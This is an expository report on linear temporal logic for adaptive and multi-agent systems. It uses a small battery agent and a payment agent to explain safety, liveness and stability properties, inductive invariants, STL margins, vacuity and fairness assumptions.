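# Safety, liveness and stability properties in temporal logic for adaptive and multi-agent systems

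## Linear temporal logic and a small example system

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. Propositional logic handles statements about a single moment, such as "the battery is empty". LTL adds operators for time, so an engineer can also write "the battery is never empty" or "every request eventually gets an answer" and know exactly which behaviours violate the requirement. LTL is mainly used for verification. The engineer writes the requirement in LTL, models the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and gives both to a program called a model checker. It either proves that the requirement holds on every possible run of the model or returns a run that violates it.

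Most requirements concern safety (something bad never happens), liveness (something good eventually happens) or stability, which here means that the system settles down once outside requests stop. A computer can check all of these completely for a small machine with fixed rules. Adaptive and multi-agent systems are harder to check. The number of states grows rapidly as agents join, an agent may change its own rules during the run, and when a neural network or a language model chooses the actions, there may be no finite model to check.

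### From tense logic to programs

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) took a "tense logic" from a textbook by the philosophers Rescher and Urquhart and adapted it for reasoning about software. Research on correctness had mostly concerned programs that read an input, compute and stop, and these can be checked by comparing the output with the input. An operating system has no final output to check because it should run indefinitely, and if it halts, something has usually gone wrong. Its users want a response to every request, which is a requirement about what happens over time.

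Pnueli had earlier used explicit clock variables in the formulas, but he came to think them too powerful. Clocks can express any dependence on time, which makes it hard to see which facts about time a proof needs. So he used only two operators, G ("always from now on") and F ("now or at some later time"), counting the present as part of the future. The requirement on the operating system then becomes G(p → Fq), which means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later. He also showed that, for a system with finitely many states, a procedure can decide whether a given formula of this language holds. Model checkers rely on this decidability.

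The modern language has two more operators, "next" and "until". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Arthur Prior mentioned "next" in 1967, and Hans Kamp introduced "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation. Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues (1980), in *On the temporal analysis of fairness*, added "until" to the logic of programs because they could not analyse fairness and responsiveness properly without it. Some authors write the four operators as G, F, X and U, and others as □, ◇, ○ and U. This report uses the second notation.

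### The battery agent

To define when an LTL formula is true or false, we start with a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, and a relation that determines which steps between states are possible. Pnueli's definition is similarly general, and he pointed out that it covers robots and even biological systems as long as they change in discrete steps.

Take a small agent with a battery. Its energy e is a whole number from 0 to 3 and starts at 3. A second variable p is 1 if a request is pending and 0 if not, and it may start at either value. At each step the agent follows one rule, with a fixed threshold θ:

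- If p = 1 and e > θ, the agent works: e falls by 1 and the request is finished business, so p becomes 0.
- Otherwise the agent charges: e rises by 1, but never above 3, and p stays as it was.

Then, if no request is pending, a new one may or may not arrive. The agent does not control arrivals, so a state can have two successors even though the agent's rule is deterministic. At most one request is pending at a time. Four values of e and two of p give eight states, and for θ = 1 the whole system fits in a small table, with each state written as (e, p).

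| State | Agent's action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | charges (already full) | (3,0) or (3,1) |
| (3,1) | works | (2,0) or (2,1) |
| (2,0) | charges | (3,0) or (3,1) |
| (2,1) | works | (1,0) or (1,1) |
| (1,0) | charges | (2,0) or (2,1) |
| (1,1) | charges | (2,1) |
| (0,0) | charges | (1,0) or (1,1) |
| (0,1) | charges | (1,1) |

The threshold θ is the only design decision here. With θ = 0 the agent would spend its last unit of energy on a request, and with θ = 3 it would never do any work.

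Formulas refer to states through atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. The battery agent needs comparisons such as e ≥ 1 and e = 3, and two named propositions, *req* and *done*. The proposition *req* is true when p = 1, and *done* is true when p = 1 and e > θ, which holds in exactly the states where the agent's next step finishes the pending request. We need *done* because p does not always become 0 when a request is finished. A new request can arrive in the same step, leaving p at 1, and an observer who watches only p would miss that the old request was finished.

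A trace is the infinite sequence of states that one run passes through. (If a program stops, the usual convention is to repeat its last state for ever, so that every trace is infinite.) Three traces of the agent with θ = 1 will be useful:

- the quiet trace, with no requests: (3,0), (3,0), (3,0), …
- the single-request trace: (3,1), (2,0), (3,0), (3,0), …
- the busy trace, on which a new request arrives whenever one can: (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (2,1), (1,1), …, alternating for ever.

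### The four operators

An LTL formula consists of atomic propositions, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and the four temporal operators, nested in any way. Each formula is true or false of a trace. To define this precisely, let σ be the trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … and let σⁱ be σ without its first i states, so that σ⁰ is σ.

- An atomic proposition is true of σ if it is true in s₀.
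- ○φ ("next φ") is true of σ if φ is true of σ¹.
- □φ ("always φ") is true of σ if φ is true of σⁱ for every i ≥ 0.
- ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true of σ if φ is true of σⁱ for some i ≥ 0.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true of σ if there is some i ≥ 0 such that ψ is true of σⁱ and φ is true of σᵏ for every k from 0 up to i − 1.

The connectives have their usual meanings. For example, ¬φ is true of a trace when φ is false of it. A formula with no temporal operator therefore concerns only the first state. We can illustrate each temporal operator with the battery agent.

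| Formula | A trace on which it is true | A trace on which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| □(e ≥ 2) | single-request: the energy runs 3, 2, 3, 3, … | busy: the energy is 1 in the third state |
| ◇(e = 1) | busy: the energy is 1 in the third state | single-request: the energy never falls below 2 |
| ○(e = 2) | single-request: the energy is 2 in the second state | quiet: the energy is still 3 in the second state |
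| (e ≥ 2) U (e = 1) | busy: the energy is 3, then 2, then 1 | single-request: e ≥ 2 always holds, but e = 1 never comes |

The order of nested operators matters. □◇(e = 1) means that the energy is 1 infinitely often, so at every point of the trace a state with energy 1 still lies ahead. ◇□(e = 1) means that the energy stays 1 from some point on. On the busy trace, □◇(e = 1) is true and ◇□(e = 1) is false.

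"Eventually" sets no deadline. A trace satisfies ◇φ if φ comes true after a million steps, though the number of steps must be finite. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give a pair of equations, called expansion laws, that show how such an open-ended statement breaks down into single steps:

◇ψ ≡ ψ ∨ ○◇ψ

φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ))

The formula φ U ψ is true at a state exactly when either ψ is true there, or φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next state. (◇ψ is the special case in which φ is the constant *true*.) Expansion laws like this one reduce a claim about an infinite future to a claim about the present and a requirement on the next state. They do not quite define "until", however. If φ holds forever and ψ never does, treating φ U ψ as true at every state would still satisfy the expansion law. The definition of U excludes this by requiring ψ to hold at some finite i. Logicians call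 the more lenient version, which allows φ to hold forever without ψ, "weak until".

People easily mistake U for its weak form. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a robotics talk in which nobody in a partly expert audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. When translating formulas into English, about half of the 57 students in the 2021 applied logic course read U in its weak sense at least once, as did nine of the eleven participants in a later talk-aloud study. Two of the 29 researchers surveyed, who already knew LTL, did too, though each answered only a small random sample of the questions. A rarer mistake was to suppose that φ has to stop being true when ψ starts. The definition doesn't require this. For example, *req* U (e = 1) is true on the busy trace, where a request is still pending when the energy reaches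 1.

### From traces to systems

So far, a formula is true or false of one trace. A system satisfies a formula only if every trace from every initial state satisfies it. If even one trace violates the formula, the system does not satisfy it, however unlikely that trace may be, because the model has no probabilities.

A system can satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. The battery agent does not satisfy ◇(e = 1), because the energy never gets that low on the quiet trace. It does not satisfy ¬◇(e = 1) either, because the energy reaches 1 on the busy trace. "The agent does not satisfy φ" means that φ is false on at least one trace, but φ may still be true on others.

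LTL treats each run as a single line with one future. Branching-time logics work with the whole tree of possible futures. In the best known of them, computation tree logic (CTL), every temporal operator comes with a quantifier over paths, either ∀ for all futures from the current state or ∃ for at least one. The CTL formula ∀□∃◇(e = 3) means "wherever the agent gets to, it is still possible to reach a full battery". This is true of the battery agent with θ = 1, since the requests could stop at any point. *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980) proves that no LTL formula has this meaning, with an argument that also applies to the battery. In a busier environment that starts with a request and sends a new one at every opportunity, the agent has only the busy trace. That is also one of its traces in the original environment, so any LTL formula that the original system satisfies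 is true of the busier one as well. But ∀□∃◇(e = 3) is true of the original system and false of the busier one, where the battery never fills up again after the start, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. Conversely, Lamport showed that ◇□P has no equivalent in the branching logic he studied, and it has none in CTL either. He preferred linear time for concurrent programs because only one of the possible futures actually happens and because the usual assumptions about fair scheduling need formulas like ◇□P. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL, but Lamport thought that more expressive power was no virtue in itself, and LTL is enough for the requirements below.

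### Three requirements on the agent

The battery should never run flat. Every request should get done. And if requests stop, the battery should end up full and stay full. As first formulas:

- Safety: □(e ≥ 1)
- Liveness: □(*req* → ◇*done*)
- Stability: ◇□¬*req* → ◇□(e = 3)

The liveness formula has the same form as Pnueli's G(p → Fq). Lamport calls this pattern "leads to" and illustrates it with REQUESTED and DONE. His models contain runs from every state, so he writes safety as INIT → □GOOD, where INIT describes a proper starting state. The battery agent's definition specifies where runs begin, so □(e ≥ 1) is enough.

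The outer □ in the liveness formula is easy to leave out. Without it, *req* → ◇*done* concerns only a request pending in the first state, and an agent that started with no request could ignore every later one without violating the formula. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate English requirements into LTL, a missing □ was the most common error, and every question in every round drew at least one answer with this error. Students got 47% of their translations wrong in each of the two later student rounds, and researchers got 28% wrong. The requirements were short sentences about a panel of coloured lights or a toy locomotive, so there is little reason to expect better from a first draft of a real specification. A model checker won't catch this kind of error, because it checks whatever formula it is given.

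With θ = 1 the agent satisfies all three formulas, and the transition table makes this easy to verify by hand.

Safety holds because every run starts with energy 3 and never reaches 0. The agent works only when its energy is 2 or 3, so working leaves at least 1, and charging never lowers the energy. The agent can reach only six of the eight states in the table.

For liveness, we check each reachable state with a pending request. In (3,1) and (2,1), *done* is true immediately. In (1,1), the agent has to charge, and the only possible next state is (2,1). So a request waits for at most one charging step, whereas ◇ requires only that *done* is eventually true.

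The stability formula is an implication, so there are two cases to check. If a trace has a point after which no request is ever pending, the agent charges at every step from then on. Its energy is at least 1, so it reaches 3 within two steps, and charging at 3 leaves it at 3. That makes ◇□(e = 3) true. On every other trace, requests keep arriving forever, so the left side of the implication is false and the formula is true. The busy trace is one of these. Its energy alternates between 2 and 1 forever, but the agent still satisfies the formula, which requires the energy to settle only if requests stop.

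## Safety: a quantity always stays above a minimum

With θ = 1, the battery agent never runs flat. With θ = 0 it can, because it then works whenever it has any energy at all. Suppose a run starts with no request pending and a new one arrives at every opportunity:

(3,0), (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (0,1), …

The agent spends the first step charging a full battery, then works three times in a row, so e = 0 after four steps. (If a request is already pending at the start, three steps are enough.) Whatever happens later, □(e ≥ 1) is false of the trace because e was 0 once, even if the agent recharges and stays at 3 forever.

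### Bad prefixes

A bad prefix of a property is a finite sequence of states that no continuation can turn into a trace satisfying the property. The five states above are a bad prefix of □(e ≥ 1). A safety property is a property for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, use this wording. The term "safety" is older: Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used it informally for a statement that something will not happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, wrote the condition out formally. In the notation used here, P is a safety property if, for every trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … that violates P, there is some i such that

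s₀ s₁ … sᵢ β violates P for every infinite sequence of states β.

Whether a prefix is bad depends only on the property, not on the system, because β can be any sequence of states, including one that the agent could never produce. So the first four states of the run above, (3,0), (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), are not a bad prefix. The θ = 0 agent must work next and will then be flat, but the sequence could continue with (2,1), as it does for the θ = 1 agent.

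Safety in this sense has little to do with danger. Alpern and Schneider's examples include serving requests in the order in which they arrive. Deadlines count too. The formula □(*req* → (*done* ∨ ○*done*)) allows the agent at most one charging step before it finishes a request, and if the agent is late, there is a definite moment at which it became late. Kupferman and Vardi cite a convenient sufficient test: if negation applies only to atomic propositions and the only temporal operators are □ and ○, the formula expresses a safety property. (To apply the test, read the implication as ¬*req* ∨ *done* ∨ ○*done*.)

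### Invariants, and a property that needs memory

The formula □(e ≥ m) is the simplest kind of safety property because e ≥ m concerns a single state. If such a condition is true in every reachable state, it is an invariant. To check it, we can look at the reachable states one at a time, in any order, and ignore how the system reached them.

For some safety properties, the history matters. Take an agent that makes payments, with a proposition *approval* that is true in the state where someone gives approval and a proposition *transfer* that is true in the state where money moves. "No transfer before approval" becomes

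(¬*transfer* U *approval*) ∨ □¬*transfer*

which is the weak "until". It's tempting to write only the first half, but then an agent that never got approval and never moved any money would violate the formula. That violation has no bad prefix, since approval could always still arrive. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of a property that mixes safety with liveness, and they proved that every property is a combination of the two.

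An invariant cannot replace this formula, because a trace satisfies an invariant exactly when each of its states, taken alone, meets a fixed condition. If the harmless trace "nothing, approval, transfer, nothing, …" satisfies an invariant, then all three kinds of state meet its condition. The trace "nothing, transfer, nothing, …", in which nobody approved the transfer, therefore satisfies it too.

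The formula also lets a single approval cover every later transfer, which is weaker than a finance department might expect. To require a fresh approval for each transfer, we can call the formula above ψ and use ψ ∧ □(*transfer* → ○ψ). Both versions allow a transfer in the same state as its approval.

We can still check the original property as an invariant if we add a state variable *approved* that becomes true at the first approval and stays true. The property is then □(*transfer* → *approved*), which concerns one state at a time. Kupferman and Vardi generalise this method by building a finite automaton that recognises bad prefixes, running it alongside the system, and checking that it never reaches an accepting state. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But for the formulas people naturally write, a much smaller automaton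 recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, which is enough to find the error.

### Proof by inductive invariant

Listing every reachable state works for the battery agent, but a realistic system has far too many. Induction avoids the list. A condition P is inductive if

- P is true in every initial state, and
- whenever P is true in a state, it is true in every possible next state.

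If both hold, P is true after any number of steps, so it is an invariant. Lamport used this method in 1977 to prove that the number of messages in a shared buffer never falls below zero or exceeds the buffer's capacity. His model allowed unfair runs, in which the scheduler picks the same process forever, and he didn't need to exclude them because they make no difference to safety. For the same reason, a guarantee that requests will eventually stop doesn't help the θ = 0 agent, whose battery can go flat before they do.

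For θ = 1, the condition e ≥ 1 is inductive, and the earlier proof that this agent never runs flat used this kind of induction. The same reasoning shows that e ≥ θ is inductive for every threshold θ.

However, an invariant need not be inductive. In an environment where requests arrive at least two steps apart, the θ = 0 agent works once, charges once, and is full again before the next request can come, so e ≥ 1 in every reachable state. But the inductive step fails, because the state (1,1) satisfies e ≥ 1, and from there the agent works and e becomes 0. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the condition is an invariant, every such state must be unreachable. The proof must therefore show that the agent never reaches (1,1).

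We can find the reason by strengthening the condition until the step goes through:

- Require e ≥ 2. This excludes (1,1), but from (2,1) the agent works and e becomes 1.
- Require also that e = 3 whenever a request is pending. This excludes (2,1). But if the request in (3,1) has been waiting for a step, the next one may arrive just as the agent finishes it, which leads to (2,1).
- Require also that any pending request has just arrived. Now the two-step gap rules out a new request in the next step.

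The full condition is that e ≥ 2 and that, if a request is pending, e = 3 and the request has just arrived. The state needs one extra bit to record whether a request arrived in the latest step, and a request pending at the start counts as just arrived. There are three cases to verify.

| Case | What happens | Why the condition holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | e = 3, perhaps with a request | any request counts as just arrived |
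| No request pending, e is 2 or 3 | the agent charges to 3, and a request may arrive | e = 3, and any request has just arrived |
| Request just arrived, e = 3 | the agent works, and no new request can arrive yet | e = 2, and no request is pending |

The condition is inductive and implies e ≥ 1, which completes the proof.

Programs can do this search, and the best-known algorithm for it is IC3. It keeps a series of sets of states, where the i-th set contains at least every state reachable within i steps. When IC3 finds a state in the latest set that leads to a violation, it works backwards and tries to show that the system cannot reach that state in so few steps. If it succeeds, it removes the state, along with as many similar states as the same argument covers. When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an inductive invariant. If the backward search reaches an initial state, the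 system can violate the property.

IC3's weakness is that it builds its conditions from clauses about individual bits. In an example circuit from Su and colleagues, two registers, d1 and d2, receive the same total by different routes, so d1 = d2 always holds. Proving this requires the extra condition r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 on the registers that feed them. The length of this condition in bit-level clauses grows exponentially with the width of the registers. Su and colleagues therefore had a language model (ChatGPT-5.2) read the counterexamples to induction and the circuit's source code and propose extra conditions for the model checker to test.

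Su and colleagues tested the combined system on three processor designs with 222 checks, 76 of which conventional tools had failed to solve in five hours each. The system proved all 43 of the hard checks on two of the designs, though one proof exceeded the time limit, and none of the 33 on the third. An instruction on the third processor can take dozens of steps, so the quick test for wrong guesses rarely caught one. The proofs don't depend on trusting the language model, because the model checker verifies both conditions of the induction. The language model could still invalidate a proof by changing the circuit or adding an assumption, and Su and colleagues counted any run in which it did so as a failure. The same two conditions apply to an agent controlled by a neural network, but the inductive step is much harder to check in that case.

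### What □(e ≥ 1) leaves open

The safest battery agent has θ = 3. It never works, so its battery is always full and it satisfies □(e ≥ 1) on every trace. Alpern and Schneider observe that a safety property can never require something to happen at some time, so an agent that does nothing will pass if doing nothing is harmless. Lamport, looking back on his 1977 paper, describes safety as a statement of what the program is allowed to do. A separate formula is needed to specify what the program must do.

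The proof is also limited to the variable e, which may not match the energy in a real battery. In the model, e is both the battery's energy and the number the agent acts on, but in a real device the agent acts on a gauge reading. If the gauge reads one unit too high, the θ = 1 agent stops working at a reading of 1, when the battery is already empty, and □(e ≥ 1) is still true of the readings. A model checker would find this failure only if the model had separate variables for the energy and the reading.

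Finally, a trace either satisfies the formula or does not, so one that stays barely above the minimum counts the same as one that stays far above it.

### The margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) adapts LTL to quantities that vary over real time, such as a voltage. Its temporal operators carry time intervals, so □ can mean "throughout the next minute". STL gives each formula a number as well as a yes-or-no answer. This number is usually called the formula's robustness, and here it is called the margin. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) gave formulas these numerical values so that they could also compute how sensitive the result is to a system's parameters.

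The margin of e ≥ m at one moment is e − m. Negating a formula reverses the sign of its margin. Joining two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their margins, and joining them with "or" gives the larger. "Always" is in effect an "and" over every moment of the trace, so the margin of □(e ≥ m) is the smallest value of e − m along the trace.

| Trace | Lowest energy | Margin of □(e ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|
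| Quiet, θ = 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Single-request, θ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Busy, θ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant requests, θ = 0 | 0 | −1 |

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) notes that a trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. If the margin is 0, the trace may do either. For example, the busy trace satisfies □(e ≥ 1) with a margin of 0 and violates the formula's negation, also with a margin of 0.

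The margin is the amount of measurement error the result can tolerate. If the readings have a margin of δ and each is wrong by at most δ, the true energy never falls below the minimum. The busy trace has a margin of zero, so a gauge error of one unit was enough to empty the battery. Raising θ to 2 keeps every reading at 2 or more, which is enough to tolerate that error but requires more charging. Each margin applies to only one trace, so a guarantee for the system requires the smallest margin over all its traces, and computing margins for a few recorded runs doesn't provide that. The margin also depends only on the lowest energy in the trace, so it doesn't measure how long the energy stays low.

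A monitor that samples a quantity can miss a dip between readings. A battery's voltage, for example, can sag while a motor starts and recover before the next sample. *RTAMT* (2020) presents a tool that computes margins while a system runs. In its continuous-time mode, the tool assumes that a signal stays constant between samples, so it would miss the sag. The sampling theorem from signal processing does not easily solve this problem. It guarantees perfect reconstruction of a signal from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency, but a proposition that jumps between true and false has no highest frequency. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) concludes that the theorem does not strictly apply to such signals.

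Samples can show that the voltage stays above the minimum between readings if we also assume something about how the signal can change. Fainekos's *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* develops a framework for testing continuous signals by analysing only their samples, provided that the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions. The simplest condition to work with by hand is a limit on how fast the signal changes. Suppose the voltage changes by at most 0.2 volts per second and the readings are one second apart. A dip between two readings has to go down and come back up within that second, so it can reach at most 0.1 volts below the lower reading. If every reading is at least 0.1 volts above the minimum, the voltage does not fall below the minimum between readings. The limit on the rate of change must also hold while the motor is starting, so an engineer should measure it then.

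## Liveness: every requested action eventually completes

If a request is pending at the start, the battery agent with θ = 3 leaves it pending forever. The trace (3,1), (3,1), (3,1), … satisfies □(e ≥ 1) but violates □(*req* → ◇*done*). We can't point to a step where this violation happened, as we can when a battery goes flat. Someone who watches only whether *req* and *done* are true sees a request that isn't done yet, however long they watch.

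### Properties without bad prefixes

A liveness property is a property that no finite sequence of states can rule out. Alpern and Schneider define it this way: P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states α, there is an infinite sequence β such that

αβ satisfies P.

In other words, P has no bad prefixes. The choice of β may depend on α, and the system need not be able to produce either. Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive, because if some α had no continuation that satisfied P, then α would be a "bad thing" that P forbids, and P would be at least partly a safety property.

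With θ = 1, □(*req* → ◇*done*) meets the definition of liveness because we can continue any α with (3,1), (3,0), (3,0), …. *done* is true in the state (3,1), so every earlier request is eventually followed by *done*, and no more requests occur after that state.

Alpern and Schneider require the second event in formulas of this kind to be possible. With θ = 3 it isn't, because *done* requires e > 3. If we include that fact in the property, the formula reduces to □¬*req*, a safety property that the single state (3,1) violates. An observer who doesn't know how the agent decides when to work has to treat *done* as still possible, so for that observer the formula expresses liveness.

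### Every property combines the two

The theorem that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property has a short proof. Take any property P.

- Let S contain the traces that have no bad prefix of P. S is a safety property, and every trace that satisfies P is in S. But S may also contain traces that violate P without a definite moment of violation.
- Let L contain the traces that satisfy P, together with all traces that have a bad prefix of P.

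A trace in both S and L has no bad prefix, so it must satisfy P. Conversely, every trace that satisfies P is in both. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, α is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are in L.

Alpern and Schneider prove this with topology, following an idea of Gordon Plotkin's. In a suitable topology on infinite sequences, the safety properties are the closed sets, the liveness properties are the dense sets, and S is the closure of P. In *Probably Safe or Live* (2014), Katoen, Song and Zhang prove a corresponding theorem for systems whose steps have probabilities.

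We can try the recipe on the payment agent and the formula ¬*transfer* U *approval*, which requires that approval comes and that no money moves before it. A bad prefix is one that contains a transfer with no approval before it or in the same state. So S is the weak "until" from earlier, (¬*transfer* U *approval*) ∨ □¬*transfer*. L contains the traces that satisfy the formula and the traces with an unapproved transfer. Every trace in which either event ever happens belongs to one of these groups, depending on which event comes first, so L is ◇(*approval* ∨ *transfer*). The result is

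¬*transfer* U *approval* ≡ ((¬*transfer* U *approval*) ∨ □¬*transfer*) ∧ ◇(*approval* ∨ *transfer*).

Alpern and Schneider use the simpler ◇*approval* as the liveness half of an "until". That works too, so the decomposition is not unique.

They also prove that if there are at least two states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. For □(e ≥ 1), these could be "e ≥ 1 always holds, or the trace ends in (3,0) repeated for ever" and the same property with (3,1) in place of (3,0). No trace can end in both ways, so only traces that satisfy □(e ≥ 1) satisfy both. A specification made up entirely of liveness properties can therefore have bad prefixes.

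### Proof by a falling number

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. An inductive invariant shows only that the system never leaves a set of states, whereas a liveness proof has to show progress. The usual method is to give each state a natural number, called its rank, that falls at every step until the required event happens. Since a natural number can't keep falling for ever, the event must happen.

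For the battery agent, let the rank of a state with a pending request be the number of charging steps the agent still needs, which is θ + 1 − e, or 0 if e is already above θ. At rank 0, *done* is true. At any higher rank the agent charges, so e rises by 1 and the rank falls by 1. This proves □(*req* → ◇*done*) for θ = 0, 1 and 2. For θ = 3, the proof fails at the state (3,1), which has rank 1. Charging a full battery changes nothing, so the rank stays at 1 and the agent gets stuck there.

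### Satisfying the formula without serving the requests

Suppose the θ = 3 agent starts with no request pending, in an environment that never sends one. It now satisfies □(*req* → ◇*done*) vacuously, because *req* is never true, and a model checker will report success. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In Beer and colleagues' experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

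A program can detect vacuity by replacing part of the formula with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then checking the system again. If we replace ◇*done* with *false*, the formula becomes □¬*req*. A system that satisfies this never gets a request, so it satisfies the original formula whether or not it completes anything. If we replace *req* with *true*, we get □◇*done*, and a system that satisfies this keeps completing actions forever, whether or not they are requested. The battery agent with θ = 1 satisfies the original formula non-vacuously, because the busy trace violates □¬*req* and the quiet trace violates □◇*done*.

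We therefore hope for a counterexample when we check □¬*req*. If the system also satisfies the original formula, this counterexample is what *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* calls an interesting witness, a run that satisfies the formula and contains a request. Adding ◇*req* to the agent's requirements instead would be a mistake, because the agent doesn't control whether requests arrive and isn't at fault if none do. Ball and Kupferman point out that tests can be vacuous even when the system is not. If no test sends a request, every test passes, and the remedy is to write more tests.

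Another gap appears when the propositions describe events, as they usually do in a log. Let *arrived* be true in a state if a request arrived in the latest step (or was pending at the start), and let *finished* be true if the latest step finished a request. The obvious formula is □(*arrived* → ◇*finished*). Suppose the θ = 1 agent finishes its first request, a second one arrives in the same step, and the agent then breaks down.

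| State | *arrived* | *finished* |
|---|---|---|
| First, (3,1) | true | false |
| Second, (2,1) | true | true |
| All later states, (2,1) | false | false |

The formula is true even though the agent never serves the second request. Because ◇ includes the present, the completion in the second state counts for both requests. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* also defines the "leads to" operator so that the response may come in the same state or a later one. The corrected formula, □(*arrived* → ○◇*finished*), is false here because nothing is finished after the second state.

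This repair would be wrong for the original propositions. In the battery agent's formula, *done* refers to the request that is pending now, so *done* in the current state should count. The single-request trace would violate □(*req* → ○◇*done*), even though the agent serves its only request immediately.

The repaired formula still allows one completion to answer several requests. The battery agent can hold only one request at a time, but a payment agent might have a queue. If three requests arrive in consecutive states and the agent then pays one and loses the other two, each arrival has a later completion and the formula is true. To exclude this, we can give each request an identifier i and require

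□(*arrived*ᵢ → ○◇*finished*ᵢ)

for every i. A finite model has only finitely many identifiers, so the system has to reuse them. It must not reuse one while the old request is still open, or the same confusion returns. This is a safety condition, and an engineer should check it separately. So is the condition that the agent makes no payment without a request, which none of these liveness formulas requires.

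### Success, or at least an answer

The word "completes" is ambiguous too. If an account is empty, the agent cannot make the payment, however well the engineer designed it. We can write two different requirements:

- □(*arrived*ᵢ → ○◇*succeeded*ᵢ): every request eventually succeeds.
- □(*arrived*ᵢ → ○◇(*succeeded*ᵢ ∨ *failed*ᵢ)): every request eventually succeeds, or the agent reports that it failed.

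Most systems can't meet the first requirement without assumptions about the outside world. The second is realistic, but an agent can satisfy it by reporting failure every time. The second requirement therefore needs a safety formula that limits when the agent may report failure, such as □(*failed*ᵢ → *obstacle*ᵢ), where *obstacle*ᵢ is true if something really prevented the payment. The report must also be true. If the agent sets *succeeded*ᵢ itself, both formulas can hold even if the money hasn't moved.

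### Fairness

A payment may never happen even if nothing prevents it. *Fairness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the example of requiring every bank transaction to eventually complete, which holds only if the system doesn't keep passing over a transaction in favor of others. An assumption that excludes traces where this happens is called a fairness assumption.

Suppose the θ = 1 battery agent shares a processor with another program. At each step a scheduler runs one of the two, and while the other program runs, the agent's energy stays the same and a pending request stays pending. In one possible trace, a request arrives and the scheduler runs only the other program from then on. The request never completes, so □(*arrived* → ○◇*finished*) fails, even though there is nothing wrong with the agent's rule.

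A step is enabled in a state if it is possible there. The two standard assumptions, which van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, write in LTL, are:

- Weak fairness: ◇□*enabled* → □◇*taken*. If a step is enabled at all times from some point on, the system takes it infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: □◇*enabled* → □◇*taken*. If a step is enabled infinitely often, even with interruptions, the system takes it infinitely often.

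The battery agent always has a step available, so weak fairness means that the scheduler runs it infinitely often. This guarantees that every request completes, because a waiting request needs at most two of the agent's turns, one to charge and one to work. We can include the fairness assumption in the formula we check, as □◇*runs* → □(*arrived* → ○◇*finished*), where *runs* is true whenever the agent gets a turn.

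Weak fairness is not enough when other processes keep disabling the step. Lamport's example is a semaphore, a shared variable that equals 1 when a resource is free. A process waits until the variable is 1, sets it to 0, uses the resource, and sets it back to 1. When Lamport assumed only weak fairness, the model checker TLC found a run in which one process waits forever while another repeatedly takes and releases the resource. The waiting process can enter whenever the variable is 1, but the other process keeps setting it back to 0, so the entry step is never continuously enabled. Strong fairness of the entry step excludes this run, and every process that wants the resource then gets it.

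Strong fairness can require far more memory than weak fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in turn. Each day, a customer arrives at the third window just after the clerk starts at the first, and leaves just before the clerk finishes at the second. The customer is waiting when the clerk moves from the first window to the second, so strong fairness requires the clerk to serve the third window eventually, but if she keeps to her fixed order she never does. They cite Fischer and Paterson's result that a strongly fair method for n windows needs at least n! memory states, whereas a weakly fair one needs n. For ten windows, that is at least 3,628,800 states rather than 10. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also note that a manager might reasonably find the fixed order good enough.

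If we assume enough fairness, we can prove things about the environment that nobody has ensured. Suppose we assume strong fairness for every transition of the original battery model with θ = 1. On the busy trace, the agent is in (2,1) infinitely often, and from there it could move to (1,0), with no new request. The trace never takes that transition, so the assumption excludes the trace. We can then prove that requests pause infinitely often and that the battery is full infinitely often. For finite systems, van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that this kind of fairness guarantees that a run reaches a given set of states exactly when the set stays reachable from wherever the system gets to. This is also equivalent to giving every transition a fixed positive probability and requiring that the run reach the set with probability 1, whatever those probabilities are. The assumption may be reasonable if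 requests arrive at random, but not if a customer never stops making them.

*Justness* (2019) warns that fairness assumptions can give false guarantees, using the example of Bart, a customer who wants a beer. Weak fairness implies that he will get one, but weaker, more realistic assumptions do not. A liveness result that depends on fairness guarantees nothing if the real scheduler or barman is not fair.

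Assumptions can also make a result vacuous. If we assume □◇*finished* for the θ = 3 agent, none of its traces satisfy the assumption, so we can "prove" that it serves every request. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) rules this out by requiring that every finite run of the system can be continued to satisfy the assumption. Weak fairness of the scheduler meets this requirement because the scheduler can always run the agent next. The assumption □◇*finished* fails the requirement at the first state, because no continuation from there satisfies it.

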